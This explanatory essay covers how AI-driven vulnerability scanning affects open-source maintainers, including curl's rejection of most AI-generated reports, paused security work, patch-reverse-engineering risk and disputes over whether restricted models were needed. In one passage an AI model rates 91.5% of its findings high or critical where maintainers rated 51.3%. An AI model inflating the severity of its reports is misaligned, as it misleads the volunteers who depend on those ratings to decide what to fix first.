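The fix for the caption reader is one line of code. Before writing it, the maintainer has to reproduce the crash on her own machine and work out whether an outsider could trigger it. Then she looks for the same mistake elsewhere, checks that the new line doesn't break anyone's site, prepares versions of the fix for older releases, and writes the notice. A false report can take nearly as long as a real one, because she has to investigate it to learn that it is false.

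Scanning costs little, and developers can run it on thousands of projects at once. Most of the other work still needs someone who knows the code. The Atlantic Council (2026) wrote in June that AI companies were finding flaws faster than anyone could sort through them. Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

Inflated severity ratings make findings harder to sort. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every finding is marked urgent, a volunteer short on time can't use the ratings to decide where to start.

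Checking AI-generated vulnerability reports can take hours and reveal little in software that experts have already examined closely, as Daniel Stenberg's project curl has found. In May, Stenberg said that after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos proved to be a vulnerability, and it was of low severity. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl has published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck. On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, because Stenberg's team could not cope with the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

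Other projects have temporarily stopped their security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that field, and that the foundation wanted to show them that they could rest. It still published 34 CVE entries in September, its highest monthly total so far, despite pausing for almost half the month. No emergency occurred during the break, though a project takes a risk when it publishes the dates of its break.

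On 8 October, Anthropic launched a free scanning service that sends reports straight to maintainers with no human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that Anthropic is solving its own problem by passing the checking on to maintainers. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This advice is sensible, but it rules out many of the projects that need help most.

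In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate patching. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but not for maintainers to take time off from their regular jobs. Anthropic's paid scanning product now runs on Mythos 5 and suggests a fix for each flaw, but a person must approve the fix.

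Careful checking before a report goes out may help more. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with a proof that the maintainers can reproduce. The maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. The average number of reports per project does not explain the difference, because it is eight for Cornelißen and about seven and a half for Anthropic. Cornelißen credits the checking. He is describing his own product, and his 15 projects may have had more time than most, but the gap is large enough for Anthropic to look into.

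### How a patch helps attackers

Every published patch also helps attackers find the flaw in the old version. In a 2026 notice, the software company Veeam warned customers that it expected attackers to study its patches and target anyone who hadn't installed them. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, has republished the notice.

Maintainers have traditionally withheld the technical details of a flaw to give users some time to update. Under the usual convention, which Anthropic follows, the details come out 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. This worked better when few people had the skill and patience to reconstruct a flaw from the patch alone, which Mythos has done in under six hours. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can also work from smaller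 public clues, which weakens the secrecy that open-source projects rely on while they prepare a fix.

One case gives a rough idea of the speed outside the laboratory. On 25 October, Gascón described a week in which people across the web had rushed to patch several serious flaws, including Node2Shell, which affects Node.js, a widely used system for running web servers. Two days later, Zorz (2026), in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, reported that Node2Shell was under active attack. A single case can't provide an average, and this one doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

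Publishing a patch can leave some people worse off for a time, because attackers can learn of the flaw from it before everyone has updated. Suppose 1,000 sites use the caption reader and only its maintainers know about the flaw. If they keep quiet, attackers have a 10% chance of finding it on their own within a year and being able to attack all 1,000 sites, which is an average of 100 exposed sites. If the maintainers publish a patch, attackers are almost certain to learn of the flaw. If 80% of owners then update in time, the other 200 sites are exposed.

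| Chance that attackers find the flaw anyway | Exposed sites without a patch, on average | Exposed sites with a patch that 80% install in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 200 |

In this simplified example, patching reduces the danger if the chance that attackers find the flaw anyway is greater than the share of owners who update too late. Patching also keeps protecting people after the first year, which the table doesn't cover. Better open-weight models make attackers more likely to find flaws, so flaws that maintainers could once have left alone now need fixing. Independent discovery does happen. The security company Wiz found and reported the PHP flaw separately from Calif, and criminals might have found it next.

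### Whether other tools could have found these flaws

Some sceptics doubt that defenders needed a restricted model. Axios' June article *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which often cost more and are harder to get. It also reports that the security firm Aisle, which sells a competing system, says it beat Mythos in several tests.

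Garrity argues that the results look ordinary. The 442 CVE entries he credits to Anthropic are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published this year, and attackers are known to have exploited only two of them. His company profits when customers rely on its data to decide which flaws matter, and his post ends with an advertisement for it. The count is still useful, and he has published the list behind it.

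The 0.5% figure excludes the flaws that partners fixed in their own products and the thousands of findings that don't have a CVE entry yet. It also weights a trivial flaw the same as one that affects much of the internet.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they claim that public models could find much of this. Opus 4.7 helped customers patch 2,100 flaws, and Calif found the PHP flaw with GPT‑5.6 Sol. But Mozilla's tally rose more than tenfold when it moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although it may not have put the same effort into both searches. HackerOne compared Mythos 5 with earlier models in two harnesses, and Mythos 5 caught more real flaws in both, with about the same precision.

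OpenAI's comparison of 948 Linux exploits with 166 also holds the harness constant, but it measures exploitation. Defenders need some of that skill to prove that a flaw is serious, but much less to write a fix such as a length check. The restricted models are therefore furthest ahead at exploitation, which matters less for repairs, and a defender without access loses less than one would expect from the exploit scores.

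Flaws may go unnoticed for years even when someone could have found them. The code and the older tools were public, yet the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD was still there when Mythos Preview found it. If the sceptics are right that ordinary tools can find such flaws, attackers can find them too, and patching the remaining ones is more urgent than Anthropic's restrictions imply.

### Is software safer on balance?

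Whether defenders have made software safer depends on how many new flaws appear as well as how many old ones they patch. A project that fixes 50 old flaws and adds 60 new ones in the same period has become less safe, and HackerOne's critical flaw shows how easily ordinary changes can create a new one.

A fairer test would give one model the same budget to search two versions of a program, one from before the repairs and one from today. If it found far fewer serious flaws in the newer version, developers would be fixing flaws faster than they were adding them. Firefox could provide such a test, but so far the two searches of it have used different models. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla fix 271 flaws in the spring, and GPT‑6 Cyber found 81 serious ones in the autumn. The second model was stronger and some of the code was new, so these figures can't show whether the browser had fewer flaws than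 before.

Researchers could also compare break-ins at organisations that scanned their software with break-ins at similar ones that didn't. Anthropic chose its partners because many people depend on them, which also makes them attractive targets. The comparison would therefore have to account for how often attackers had succeeded against each group before April.

So far, the evidence of greater safety is limited to particular products. Several hundred flaws in Firefox have been fixed, and its users probably have most of the fixes. Other people's open-source projects have received 629 patches, but Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. Garrity found attacks on only two of 442 flaws. That would be good news if users had updated in time, but it could equally mean that most of the flaws were never worth attacking, or that nobody noticed the attacks. One of the two,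 a critical flaw in the website publishing system Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in.
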